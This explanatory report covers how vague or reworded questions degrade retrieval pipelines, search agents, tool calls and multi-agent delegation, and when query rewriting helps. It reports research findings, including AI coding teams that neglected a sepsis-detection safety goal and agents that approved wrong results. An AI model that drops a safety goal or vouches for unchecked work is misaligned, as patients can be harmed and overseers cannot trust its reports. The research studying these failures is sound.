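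| Natural Questions, BM25 | 35.9 | 23.6 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 25.9 | 17.1 |
| BioASQ, BGE | 36.1 | 33.0 | 34.8 | 30.2 | 30.4 | 27.8 |
| BioASQ, BM25 | 45.2 | 25.0 | 37.9 | 33.4 | 35.9 | 29.9 |

Redundant words hurt BM25 much more than BGE on all three datasets, presumably because every extra word can match an irrelevant passage. With typos in 25% of words, BM25 lost a slightly smaller share of its recall than BGE on HotpotQA, but a larger share on the other two datasets. These results give little support to Perçin and colleagues' conclusion that word matching copes better with typos.

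To isolate the model, the researchers tested it without search in two settings. In one, it had no documents and answered from memory. In the other, the "oracle" setting, it received only correct documents. Accuracy in the oracle setting estimates a in the formula. Accuracy from memory estimates b less precisely, because a real pipeline that misses the evidence still gives the model five other passages, which may mislead it. On BioASQ, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.71 with correct documents and 0.61 with the passages that BGE found, so a perfect search would have added ten points even for well-worded questions.

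Typos lowered accuracy a lot when the models answered from memory. When the models were given correct documents, they mostly recovered, especially if only 10% of the words had typos. Ambiguity lowered accuracy in both settings. This is partly to be expected, because some of the ambiguous versions removed information by replacing a specific word with a general one, such as "rapper" with "artist".

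Perçin and colleagues then checked whether the whole pipeline's losses tracked those of the search component or the model. Across questions, they correlated the change in the final score with the change in recall and with the change in the model's score without a search. On Natural Questions, with BGE and Llama, the final loss tracked the search loss more closely for all five changes to the questions, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.40 against at most 0.16 for the model alone. On BioASQ, typos still hurt mainly through the search, but the final loss from redundant text had a correlation of 0.05 with the search loss and 0.35 with the model's loss in the oracle setting. A better search component would therefore do little for long-winded medical questions in that pipeline.

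These correlations are weak and don't show how many points each component lost, but they do indicate which one to check first. A developer can test this more directly by swapping components. If the pipeline receives the reworded question with the passages retrieved for the original question, any remaining loss comes from the model.

### Searching again after a poor result

An agent can read its search results and try another query. Tests from 2026 suggest that this fixes many bad searches, but agents still lose much of their accuracy on badly worded questions.

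The most encouraging results come from *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, which has 2,250 human-written questions about 800 PDF files. Limited to one step, Gemini 3 Pro answered about 12% of the questions correctly, while people using the same search engine got about 50% on their first query. With nine steps, Gemini caught up with people at around 80%. Strong agents changed their queries more between attempts. On a scale where 0 means no change in meaning, the average change per step was 0.38 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had 80.6% accuracy, and 0.10 for GPT-4.1 Nano, which had 19.5%. The small changes may not explain GPT-4.1 Nano's low accuracy, because a weak model is worse at many things. The test questions were well worded, so the results show how well agents recover from their own poor queries rather than from a user's.

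Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) made a stricter comparison in *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering*, giving Claude Sonnet 5 the same search engine in two systems. The fixed pipeline ran a fixed set of queries and passed the model 15 passages. The agent could search any number of times and got five passages each time. Over 120 questions about historical archives, the agent averaged 4.21 out of 5 and the pipeline 4.12, a difference that could easily be chance. The agent did better on 41 questions and worse on 44.

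On the 18 questions where the agent found the key document only after its first round of searching, it beat the fixed pipeline by 0.54 points on average. One of these questions concerned an edict relayed on the ninth day of the fifth month, and the agent's third search returned the wrong part of the right document. Restoring the date to the query let the agent find the missing part on its fourth search, and it scored 5 where the fixed pipeline scored 1.

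On another question, the extra search caused the error. The question asked how much customs revenue was actually transferred to Fujian, and the correct answer was 340,000 taels. In its second search, the agent replaced "final actual total" with the broader "total amount allocated". It then found documents about other transfers, added three of the amounts together and answered 1,100,000. Each figure had a source, so the agent had no reason to keep searching. Repeated searching also costs more, up to 3.6 times as much as a fixed pipeline in the comparison by *Is Agentic RAG worth it?* (2026).

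Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues (2026), in *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations*, tested badly worded questions on two systems. One of them, Search-o1, lets a model write new queries while it reasons. With the 32-billion-parameter model QwQ, Search-o1's accuracy on multi-step questions fell from 63.4% to 50.6% when the questions had spelling errors. This 20% relative loss is no better than the average loss in the single-search pipelines that Cao and colleagues tested, although the models and questions differ. Rewordings by people were about as harmful, lowering the same system's accuracy from 59.2% to 43.4% when it used vector search.

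The damage often appeared in later searches. In one example, an annotator's garbled question asked which of two films had the director who was born earlier. The first two searches were almost the same as for the original question, and both succeeded. The third found nothing useful, and the fourth looked for a "korean" director of *Harvest: 3,000 Years*, which is an Ethiopian film. Across the test, the further a query strayed from the original question's query, the more often the search missed the evidence. Jang and colleagues say that answers rarely recover after that. The two models they used, QwQ and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old, and stronger models would probably stray less.

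Much of the difficulty is that a bad search usually looks like a good one. When a database query fails, the agent gets an error message or an empty result, which signals that it should try again. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026), which covers queries to graph databases, reports that a system that retried after such failures recovered 91.7% of them. Some of the recovered queries may still have been wrong, since a query can count as recovered without returning the correct answer. A document search, by contrast, nearly always returns something, and passages about the wrong club look much like passages about the right one.

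An outside check helps only a little. *Harness-Search* (2026) adds an auditor that can send an agent back to search when it decides to stop. Where the agent still lacked some of the evidence, further searching found at least one new relevant document in about a fifth of cases (347 of 1,667). Rewording the query may also bring back many of the same documents. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a search that settled on a neighbouring topic in its early rounds. After 12 rounds of differently worded queries, its 60 results contained only 28 different documents, and it never covered the two most important parts of the question.

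Failed searches also tend to accumulate. In *QREF* (2026), runs in which every batch of queries was useful ended in a correct answer 26.8% of the time (11 of 41), compared with 6.2% (16 of 259) for runs with at least one useless batch. Hard questions probably cause both useless queries and wrong answers, so the gap overstates the effect of a bad query alone.

Searching again helps least when the question leaves something out. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details from research questions, gave them to three agents that write long reports, and scored each report against the complete question. Removing a limit such as a period or a place, or replacing a technical term with a general word, lowered the scores significantly for most agents and datasets. When all such details were removed, the agents found more new documents but didn't draw on them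 more in later queries. A larger share of the words in their queries came from neither the question nor anything they had read, which suggests that the agents were filling the gap with their own assumptions. For the two agents that cited sources, the citations supported the claims about as well as before, so checking them would not have shown a reader that the report answered a different question.

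## How do unclear instructions spread into analysis, tool calls and delegated work?

A vague question harms a search by pushing the right passage off a short list. It does damage in more places when the system also analyses data, calls tools and delegates work. Suppose the manager of an online shop asks an agent on 10 February, "What was our average revenue per active customer last quarter?" An active customer could be one who has an open account, has logged in or has placed an order. The shop's financial year starts on 1 February, so "last quarter" could mean November to January or, by the calendar, October to December. The question has at least six readings, and the agent will probably answer only one.

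### A wrong reading in a database query

A data-analysis agent usually writes a query in SQL, the standard language for databases, runs it and describes the result. Suppose a shop asks for its average quarterly revenue per active customer. It took $1.2 million in the quarter and has 10,000 open accounts, of which 6,000 logged in and 4,000 placed an order. The average is $120, $200 or $300, depending on whether "active" means having an open account, logging in or placing an order, and all three queries run without an error.

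How the agent reads the instruction also affects which tables it combines, and combining them can introduce errors. If the agent takes "active" to mean logging in, it may join the orders table to the logins table to keep only orders from customers who logged in. The join makes one row for every matching pair of order and login, so a customer with one $50 order and four logins adds $200 to the revenue unless the agent removes the repeats first. The final report confidently gives a single number, and the manager can't tell from it that the agent chose a definition or that the join counted some orders more than once.

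Most tests of database querying accept only one correct answer per question, so they are little help in studying this problem. AmbiQT (Bhaskar and colleagues, 2023) and AMBROSIA (Saparina and Lapata, 2024) are exceptions. AmbiQT has more than 3,000 questions that each fit two plausible queries, for example because the answer could come from one table or from a join of two. AMBROSIA's questions stay ambiguous even when the model can see the database. The models of the time did badly at finding all the valid readings in both tests. Newer models probably find more of them, but if an agent finds two readings and reports only one, the manager still gets a single number.

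A second agent could question the definition, but groups of agents often keep a wrong reading once they have it. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examines debates, in which several models answer the same question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. The team ran 7,300 tasks in fields such as medicine, finance, ethics and coding, using open models with 3 to 120 billion parameters, and 3,543 of the tasks ended in a wrong answer. From the 3,211 failures that lasted more than one round, they built a taxonomy with six broad categories: reasoning, communication, consensus, recovery, coordination, and tool and evidence use.

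Reasoning errors appeared in 35% of both failed debates and a comparison set of 500 successful ones. The largest relative difference was in the taxonomy's "persistent wrong framing" category, where the group keeps a mistaken interpretation from round to round. This happened in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones. Agents agreed too early in 71% of failed debates and 20% of successful ones. They also grew more confident over the rounds when their answers were wrong, so a confident tone is poor evidence that an agent checked the definition.

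Part of this contrast follows from how the labels are defined, because a group that never drops a wrong interpretation will nearly always end with a wrong answer. The labelling model didn't know how the debates ended, which helps, but the figures are still more useful for describing failure than for explaining it. The debates also used test questions with fixed answers, so the models mostly produced the wrong framing themselves rather than inheriting it from a vague user.

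On two sets of multi-step questions, giving the agents a search tool cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while raising the number of agents from three to seven made no significant difference. For the shop, this suggests that letting the agent look up the finance department's definition of "active" would help more than adding a second analyst who also has to guess.

### Descriptions that lead to the wrong tool or the wrong value

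The agent may reach the shop's data through a ready-made tool instead of writing SQL. Suppose the tool's description is "Gets customer statistics" and it has a `status` parameter. The agent sees "active" in the question and uses it as the value of `status`. The code behind the tool then counts every open account. The agent can't read that code, so the tool's author has unknowingly decided what the manager's question means.

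Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reports that the most common failures in tool use are wrong tools and wrong parameters, especially when tools have similar names such as `notification-send-user` and `notification-send-channel`. In its example of unclear parameters, the definition of a tool that opens support tickets requires the due date to be text, but doesn't specify whether to write "2024-11-06" or "Nov 6, 2024", or whether a user's ID looks like "12345" or "USR-12345". In an internal test, adding a few sample calls to such definitions raised accuracy on complex parameters from 72% to 90%. Anthropic sells the feature, but it is plausible that sample calls help, because one call shows the format of several parameters.

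The number of tool descriptions matters as well as their wording. Five common services came with 58 tools, whose definitions took up about 55,000 tokens before the agent had read any request. Anthropic added a search step that loads only the definitions relevant to the current task. With large sets of tools, accuracy rose from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for the newer Opus 4.5.

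Improving a tool's description can also correct unintended model behaviour. Anthropic's *Writing effective tools for agents* reports that when the company launched web search for Claude, the model needlessly added "2025" to its queries, which skewed the results, until the tool's description was improved. The same post recommends naming a parameter `user_id` rather than `user`. This seems to conflict with the earlier test of email tools, where models avoided the tool whose field was called `recipient_id`. The two are consistent if a parameter's name should match the value the tool needs, so that "ID" appears in the name of a field that takes an ID but not in the name of one that takes an email address.

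Controlled tests show that rewriting tool descriptions can improve how agents use tools. *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with a tool that returns a scientific work's publication year. Asked about Newton's law of universal gravitation, an agent passed "Law of Universal Gravitation" as the title, a reasonable guess but not the name of a publication. When the description said that the tool needs the full title, the agent passed *Philosophiæ Naturalis Principia Mathematica* and the call worked.

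The experiment compared three versions of the descriptions for 4,585 tools: the originals, rewrites by a language model following general guidelines, and descriptions from a model that Guo and colleagues had trained. The guidelines included stating when to use a tool and which values its parameters accept. The trained model had learned from 991 other tools to write good descriptions from a tool's formal definition alone. An agent based on GPT-4.1 then worked through 764 queries. After each step, the test supplied the correct tool's result, whatever the agent had chosen, so the scores reflect the descriptions rather than errors carried over from earlier steps.

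On queries that needed several tools, the agent succeeded 33.5% of the time with the original descriptions, 41.5% with the guideline rewrites and 44.6% with the trained model's versions. The guideline rewrites accounted for 8.0 of the 11.1 points gained. On queries that needed one tool, they did slightly better than the trained model's versions, at 61.6% against 60.7%. The trained model's advantage grew with the number of tools. In further tests with more than 150 tools available, where the agent had to continue from its own earlier choices, the trained model's descriptions raised the success rate by about 61% on average, in relative terms.

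*A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) found something similar in a working product, where an agent reads descriptions of skills to decide where to send a request. A model rewrote the descriptions using a list of requests that had gone to the wrong skill and requests that the right skill had missed. One rewrite achieved most of the available improvement, measured against hand-tuned descriptions, so a developer with poor tool descriptions should probably try one careful rewrite before building a program that tries hundreds.

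*From Docs to Descriptions* altered tool descriptions in controlled ways and measured the effect on which tools the models picked. Faults in describing a tool's function had the largest effect, at 11.6%, followed by faults in factual accuracy, at 8.8%. The other two qualities tested were completeness and brevity.

Rewriting tool descriptions does not always help. Descriptions produced by EasyTool, an older method, did worse than the originals in the test by Guo and colleagues, probably because it was tuned for models from 2023. Strong models also have less to gain on easier tests. Better descriptions added at most 1.4 points to the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro on a well-known benchmark of tool calls.

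### Briefs that overlap or leave a gap

Suppose an orchestrator turns the manager's question into a quarterly report and asks one subagent to "find last quarter's revenue" and another to "count active customers". The first uses November to January, and the second uses October to December and counts logins. Each result is defensible on its own, so neither subagent would find a mistake by checking its own work. The orchestrator then divides one result by the other and reports a figure that matches none of the six readings.

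Duplicated research, as in the semiconductor case, wastes tokens in a system that, by Anthropic's count, already uses about 15 times as many as a chat. The subagents in Anthropic's research system also couldn't coordinate with each other, and the lead agent couldn't steer them while they worked, so a subagent that misread its brief continued until it finished. Early versions sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple query. Anthropic fixed this by adding instructions for the lead agent to use one subagent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. The company gives examples of these problems but no before-and-after figures for the improved briefs.

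It does report that a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on its internal research test. That gain can't be attributed to delegation alone, because the team also used many more tokens. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation in results on a test of web browsing. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) argue that most comparisons of agent designs share this flaw, since the larger system usually also gets more information. They gave five designs the same model, tools and prompt template on 100 prediction-market questions. The differences between pairs of designs were then too small to pass a strict statistical test.

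*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines agent teams that divide up work instead of debating an answer. The researchers and expert annotators first drew up a list of failures from 150 traces. The annotators agreed well, with a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model then applied the list to more than 1,600 traces of programming, mathematics and general tasks from seven agent frameworks.

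The list has 14 failure modes in three groups. System design, which includes the specification of tasks and roles, accounts for about 44% of the failures. Misalignment between agents, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring another agent's input, accounts for about 32%, and poor checking of the result for about 24%.

The 44% is an upper limit on what clearer instructions could fix, and the real share is probably well below it, because that group also covers agents that disobey a task specification, repeat completed steps or lose the conversation history. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite a figure of 79% for failures that come from specification and coordination rather than from the underlying model, but that figure dates from an early draft. The labels also don't rule out the model as a cause. They describe what went wrong in a run, and a better model might have succeeded with the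 same prompts.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to repair two of the systems. One was ChatDev, a simulated software company whose agents play roles such as chief executive and programmer. It originally completed 8 of 32 programming projects (25.0%). Prompts that defined each role more clearly raised this to 11 (34.4%), and a redesign that let the agents keep revising until a senior agent approved the work raised it to 13 (40.6%). The two-project difference between the redesign and the better prompts could easily be chance. In the other system, which solved school mathematics problems, better prompts raised the score from about 85% to 90%. Better role prompts helped both systems, but ChatDev still failed on about two-thirds of its projects with them.

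The 14 failure modes come from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that each keep their own private information, as when one company's agent hires another's. Some of its failure modes have no counterpart among the 14, such as wording-driven discovery, where the phrasing of a request affects which agent is found. Another failure mode, scope distortion, is a sharper form of disobeying the task specification. In these systems, no one can read the whole conversation to check how the other side interpreted the brief.

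### When every brief is clear but nobody owns the goal

A team can also fail when all its briefs are clear. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked Claude models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The goals were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost to at most $1,000 per patient.

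The two goals conflict by design, so the researchers could see which one the agents gave up. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 95% of them means treating at least 27 people, which brings the average cost to at least $1,445. Keeping the average to $1,000 allows at most 14 treatments, so the program would miss at least half the sepsis cases.

In one version, a single agent did the whole job, while in the other a project manager divided it into eight modules and gave each to a coder running the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the sepsis detection rate of the team's program was 59 percentage points lower than that of the single agent's. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about five with Opus 4.1 and one with Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models don't always have larger gaps, though. On a second task, a news recommender that had to limit misinformation,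 Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points.

The agents knew about both goals, so the problem wasn't a sentence missing from their instructions. In the teams, agents less often ran the finished program on real data, less often noticed that it was missing sick patients, and less often fixed the problem when they did notice. Each coder had a module to finish, and no one's module included checking whether the whole system was safe.

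The researchers tried several remedies. In one, the project manager wrote a safety specification and shared it with every coder before dividing the work. In another, the manager named one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much of each improvement came from testing, noticing and fixing. The table gives the results for all five models on the sepsis task.

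| Change from the basic team | Gain in sepsis cases caught (points) | Gain left after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 3.9 | 84% |
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 3.2 | 74% |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 | 76% |
| Safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 | 6% |
| Specification and lead together | 31.8 | 12.0 | 62% |

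Naming a lead helped mainly by getting someone to test the whole program and repair it. The specification did not lead to such testing. It seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious within their own module, but its effect alone was modest and varied across models. Combining the two was the most reliable remedy on both programming tasks. Having agents review each other's modules did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems.

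The regression is weaker evidence than the experiment. The model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had turned out, which could have made it more likely to find neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence for every label. On the news recommender, the three behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model. The agents were also all Claude models.

In the shop's report, a shared document that defines "active" and "last quarter" would stop the subagents from choosing different definitions. Someone would still have to check that the final division makes sense, and each subagent can reasonably treat that as somebody else's job unless the orchestrator's instructions assign it.

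### How errors add up over many steps

If every step of a run is right 95% of the time, errors are independent and nothing catches them, a run of ten steps is right

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

or 60% of the time. If checks catch and repair half the errors, each step fails 2.5% of the time, and the run succeeds 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 78% of the time. At 20 steps the two figures fall to 36% and 60%. People often use this kind of sum to argue that long agent runs can't be reliable, or that a little checking will make them so.

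Real systems don't fit either case, partly because errors share causes. Suppose 5% of requests contain a term so ambiguous that all ten steps go wrong, and the rest go perfectly. Each step is then right 95% of the time, and so is the whole run. At the other extreme, if no two errors fell in the same run, half of all runs would contain one. Step accuracy of 95% is therefore compatible with a success rate anywhere from 50% to 95%, even when no errors are caught, so a developer has to measure the whole run.

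A step's accuracy also depends on the results of earlier steps. The test by Guo and colleagues supplied correct results after every step, which is the right way to study a description but makes each step look more accurate than it would be in a real run. Errors can also lead to further errors. In the debates that Pitre and colleagues studied, agents that had agreed too early later ignored a tool's result 2.8 times as often as agents at the same point in other debates. The early agreement may not have caused this, since hard questions could produce both. Anthropic notes that one failed step can send an agent on an entirely different path, so a run may not have a fixed ten steps whose accuracies can be multiplied.

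At least one error appeared in 91.2% of the 500 successful debates, so an error in one step often doesn't ruin the result. When most agents began with a wrong answer, the group ended with the right one only about a third of the time, while groups that began with mostly right answers lost the right answer about 9% of the time.

The chance of catching an error also varies widely with the type of error, which an average of "half" hides. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the 14 failure modes to agents that carry out investigations. For all three models, the mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones was incorrect verification, where the agent checks a wrong result and approves it. This happened in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones with Gemini 3 Flash, and in 94% and 50% with GPT-OSS-120B. Some gap between failed and successful runs is unavoidable, because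 an agent that approves a wrong result will tend to end with one. Still, the high rates show that these agents did check their work and that the checks often failed.

Suppose half of the errors in the ten-step run are malformed queries, which always produce an error message, and the other half are wrong definitions, which never do. If the agent repairs every malformed query, the run succeeds 78% of the time, as before. The other 22% of runs all contain a wrong definition, and the manager could not tell this from the reports.

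## Does rewriting the question before searching help?

In several tests, search did worse with a rewritten question than with the user's own words. Rewriting seems like an easy way to fix typos and chatty phrasing, but the model that does it normally hasn't seen the documents being searched.

### Three ways to change a query

Direct rewriting is the simplest method. *Query Rewriting for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Ma, Gong and colleagues, 2023) introduces a pipeline called Rewrite-Retrieve-Read. A model reads the question and writes one or more search queries, or none if it judges that no search is needed. A search engine runs the queries, and a model answers using the results. The experiments used Bing. One question asked for the 2017 film in which Lady Mary-Gaye Curzon's youngest daughter appears with two named actors. Searching with the whole question missed the answer.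 The model wrote one query about the daughter and another about a 2017 film with those actors, and the results included the answer.

Rewriting the question before searching helped only slightly on HotpotQA. ChatGPT gave exactly the right answer to 32.4% of questions from memory, 30.5% when it searched with the question as written and 32.8% when it rewrote the question first. Rewriting therefore did little more than recover what was lost by searching with the original question. Ma and colleagues also trained a small model to write the queries, rewarding it when the final answer was right and when the search results contained the answer. This raised the score to 34.4%.

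Decomposition, or splitting a question into simpler ones, suits questions with several parts. In *Question Decomposition for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a model splits the question, the system searches for each part, and a reranker picks the best passages from the combined results. This works when the parts are independent, but it would fail on the Benedetti question, because nobody can write a good query about the club's division before knowing the club. *RAGSmith* (2025) describes the alternative, in which the system searches for the first part and puts the key name from the results into the next query. The Benedetti pipeline does this with its second search.

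HyDE, short for hypothetical document embeddings, is the method that Cao and colleagues tried on reworded questions, in which a made-up answer serves as the query. Gao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Zero-Shot Dense Retrieval without Relevance Labels*, introduced it for vector search. The made-up paragraph may contain false details. It still resembles the passage the user needs more than a question does, in the way that one footballer's biography resembles another. To make the result less dependent on any one paragraph, the system can write N of them and average their vectors with that of the question:

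v = (f(d₁) + … + f(d_N) + f(q)) / (N + 1)

Here f is the network that turns text into a vector, d₁ to d_N are the made-up paragraphs and q is the question.

HyDE was meant for search components that had not been trained on pairs of questions and relevant passages. On a web-search test, it raised such a component's nDCG@10 from 0.445 to 0.613. This measure scores the first ten results from 0 to 1 by how many are relevant and how near the top the relevant ones are.

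A trained search component benefited much less. It scored 0.621 without HyDE, 0.674 when a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model wrote the paragraphs, and 0.602 when an 11-billion-parameter model did.

### A test where rewriting did harm

Kotte (2026), in *Not All Queries Need Rewriting*, tested direct rewriting as many products do it, where a model sees only the question and its rewrite replaces the original. Kotte prompted Ministral 8B, a small open model, to write a clearer query that kept the user's intent and added relevant context. The test sets were 648 financial questions over 57,000 documents, 300 scientific claims over 5,000 documents, and 50 questions about COVID-19 over 171,000 documents. Kotte used two vector search components, MPNet and BGE, each in its ordinary form and after a little extra training on financial questions. The table gives the relative change in nDCG@10 after rewriting.

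| Search component | Financial questions | Scientific claims | COVID-19 literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNet | −10.3% | −0.1% | +8.9% |
| BGE | −8.7% | +2.1% | +1.7% |
| MPNet, trained on finance | −10.9% | +0.1% | +10.6% |
| BGE, trained on finance | −6.1% | −1.1% | −0.7% |
| Average | −9.0% | +0.3% | +5.1% |

The financial loss appears in all four rows and is far too large to be chance. The COVID gain is much less certain. For ordinary MPNet it was 0.046 on the 0–1 scale, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.094, and it did not meet the stricter significance threshold that Kotte set for testing three datasets at once. Nearly all of the gain came from MPNet, the weaker component on these questions. MPNet scored 0.559 with rewriting, while BGE scored 0.672 without it, so switching from MPNet to BGE raised the score over three times as much as rewriting did.

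### Toward or away from the documents' words

Of the 648 financial questions, 225 got worse results after rewriting, 122 got better ones and 301 hardly changed. One of the worst cases was "Is it possible to transfer stock into my Roth IRA?" (a Roth IRA is a type of American retirement account). The rewrite replaced "transfer" with "rollover". The relevant document, which uses only "transfer", dropped from first place to below tenth, and the score fell from 1.0 to 0.0.

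Other rewrites added something the user hadn't said. One turned a personal-finance question about "taking over payments" into a question about e-commerce platforms, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0. Formal language also hurt results. When a user asked whether it makes sense to do your "homework" on stocks, the rewrite asked about "conducting independent research", but the relevant document uses the word "homework".

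On the COVID questions, the same kind of change often helped. One user wrote "2019-nCOV", an early name for the virus. The rewrite used "COVID-19", as most of the documents do, and the score rose from 0.32 to 0.87. Changing "rapid testing" to the standard medical term "rapid diagnostic tests" raised another question's score from 0.21 to 0.54.

Kotte found that about 95% of rewrites replaced some of the question's words, and that this share was nearly the same whether the results got better or worse. Kotte concludes that a rewrite helps if the new words are closer to those in the documents and hurts if they are further away. These components evidently still depend a good deal on exact words, even though vector search is supposed to match meanings.

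Kotte's measurements support this explanation only weakly. Rewriting lowered the share of a financial question's words that occur in its relevant documents from 0.564 to 0.550, a statistically significant but tiny drop. On the COVID questions this share stayed near 0.98, probably because each question has many relevant papers, which together contain almost every word. Kotte therefore also divided the new word's frequency in the whole collection by the old word's. This ratio averaged 1,153 for COVID questions whose scores improved and 2.7 for those whose scores fell, but a few extreme cases such as "2019-nCOV" produce most of that gap. The medians were 2.54 and 1.99, and questions whose scores didn't change had the highest median, 2.81.

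The wording of the rewriting prompt affected how often rewriting did harm. Results got worse for 23.6% of the financial questions when the prompt told the model to preserve every technical term, name and number, compared with 35.3% under the original prompt and 42.4% under one that invited the model to expand freely. These rates don't count the questions that improved, so they don't show whether the cautious prompt was better than not rewriting the questions.

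The rewriting model in this study is small, and so are the search components, at about 110 million parameters each. GPT-4o mini also lowered the financial score, by 7.7%, but it is neither large nor recent. A stronger model would probably not have brought in e-commerce, but without text from the collection it still couldn't determine that the relevant document uses the word "transfer".

### Rewriting only some of the questions

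A system could try to detect and discard harmful rewrites. Kotte trained a simple statistical classifier to predict harm from the change in word overlap with the relevant documents, the share of new words and the change in length. This test was easier than real use, because a live system doesn't know which documents are relevant. Even so, the classifier had an AUC of only 0.593 on the financial questions. AUC is the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen harmful rewrite a higher risk than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. At the best threshold it caught 86.5% of the harmful rewrites, but only 38.9% of those it flagged were harmful, slightly more than the 35.3% among all rewrites. Using the classifier to filter rewrites gave a search score of 0.499, compared with 0.500 for never rewriting.

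Always choosing the better of the original question and its rewrite would have scored 0.530, so no method of choosing between them could gain more than three points on these questions. The limit was also about three points on scientific claims, and eight on COVID. There is more to gain where users' vocabulary differs from that of the documents, but 50 questions are too few to estimate how much.

A system also gets no warning when it makes the wrong choice about rewriting. Tang and colleagues note that a pipeline that rewrites too freely still returns an answer, and that finding the mistake requires also searching with the original question.

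### Strong search components gain the least

*Benchmarking Information Retrieval Models on Complex Retrieval Tasks* (Killingback and Zamani, 2025) tested much larger search components on eight hard tasks, including finding a film from a half-remembered plot, a clinical trial for a patient's history, and the theorem that would solve a mathematical problem. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Google's open model, wrote the replacement queries. Each was HyDE-style text rather than a paraphrase, and took the form of a direct answer, a made-up document, or a chain of reasoning with a draft answer. The table gives the average nDCG@10 for five of the nine search components.

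| Search component | Original question | Made-up answer | Made-up document | Whole reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (word matching) | 0.128 | 0.172 | 0.195 | 0.180 |
| Snowflake (0.3 billion parameters) | 0.182 | 0.230 | 0.237 | 0.235 |
| GTE Qwen 1.5B | 0.266 | 0.274 | 0.266 | 0.244 |
| Promptriever (8 billion) | 0.318 | 0.309 | 0.301 | 0.321 |
| GTE Qwen 7B | 0.346 | 0.302 | 0.280 | 0.289 |

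Every form of rewriting helped the two weakest search components and hurt the strongest. With made-up answers, the gap between BM25 and GTE Qwen 7B narrowed from 0.218 to 0.130, which suggests that the results depended more on Gemma's stored knowledge and less on the search component.

The effect varies widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On theorems, searching with a made-up answer raised BM25's score from 0.021 to 0.315 and the strongest component's from 0.374 to 0.427. A mathematical problem shares few words with the theorem behind it, and a language model can often name the theorem. On questions about half-remembered films, the same method cut the strongest component's score from 0.253 to 0.114, probably because Gemma often guessed the wrong film. Killingback and Zamani expect a larger rewriting model to do better on tasks like this one, where the question has a definite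 answer.

Bigdeli, Incesu and colleagues (2026), in *A Reproducibility Study of LLM-Based Query Reformulation*, found a similar pattern on easier questions. They ran ten published methods on nine datasets, with the same settings for each method. With GPT-4.1 writing the text, the best method raised BM25's average score across six of the datasets from 0.421 to 0.526. All ten methods lowered the average for SPLADE, a form of word matching in which a neural network already adds related words. On a web-search test, BM25 with the best method scored 0.695, close to the 0.702 that the vector component BGE scored with the original questions. A developer who has only keyword search can therefore gain a lot from rewriting on some collections. On the financial questions, though, BM25 never scored above 0.269, while BGE scored 0.406 without rewriting.

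### Questions that make no sense alone

The evidence for rewriting is strongest in conversations, where a message often depends on the ones before it. For example, a user asks what "Neighborhood Watch" is, learns that it is an episode of the television series *White Collar*, and then asks "which episode is it?" The last question names neither the episode nor the series, so a search component can do little with it alone.

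Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Synthetic Query Rewrites Capture User Intent Better than Humans*, compared searches with and without rewriting on a collection of conversations that average 13 turns. They used MRR@5, which scores each search by the position of the first relevant passage, with 100 for first place, 50 for second, and so on, and zero if no relevant passage is in the top five. On the training conversations, the users' messages alone scored 9.24 on average, rewrites by people scored 37.70, and rewrites by GPT-4o scored 43.41. Carelessness may partly explain the lower score for people, since the human rewrite of "which episode is it?" only removed the question mark.

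GPT-4o scored 61.31 when it could also read the correct passage and the answer before rewriting the question. This is not a fair test of rewriting, because the new queries contain clues that no live system would have. About a tenth of the names in them came only from the passage or the answer, compared with 6% for human rewrites. Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on these queries and gave it only the conversation at test time. It scored 56.34 on new conversations, slightly above the 53.93 for human rewrites. Another design, which adds a guessed answer to the rewrite, scored 68.39 with the same training examples and 55.25 when trained on human rewrites.

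A model can match people at rewriting questions, and searching with either's rewrite works far better than searching with the message alone. Rewriting took 0.36 of the 0.83 seconds that the small model's pipeline needed per answer. It can also introduce errors. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* tested 750 questions turned into conversations and traced part of the loss in performance to the initial reformulation, where the system loses the question.

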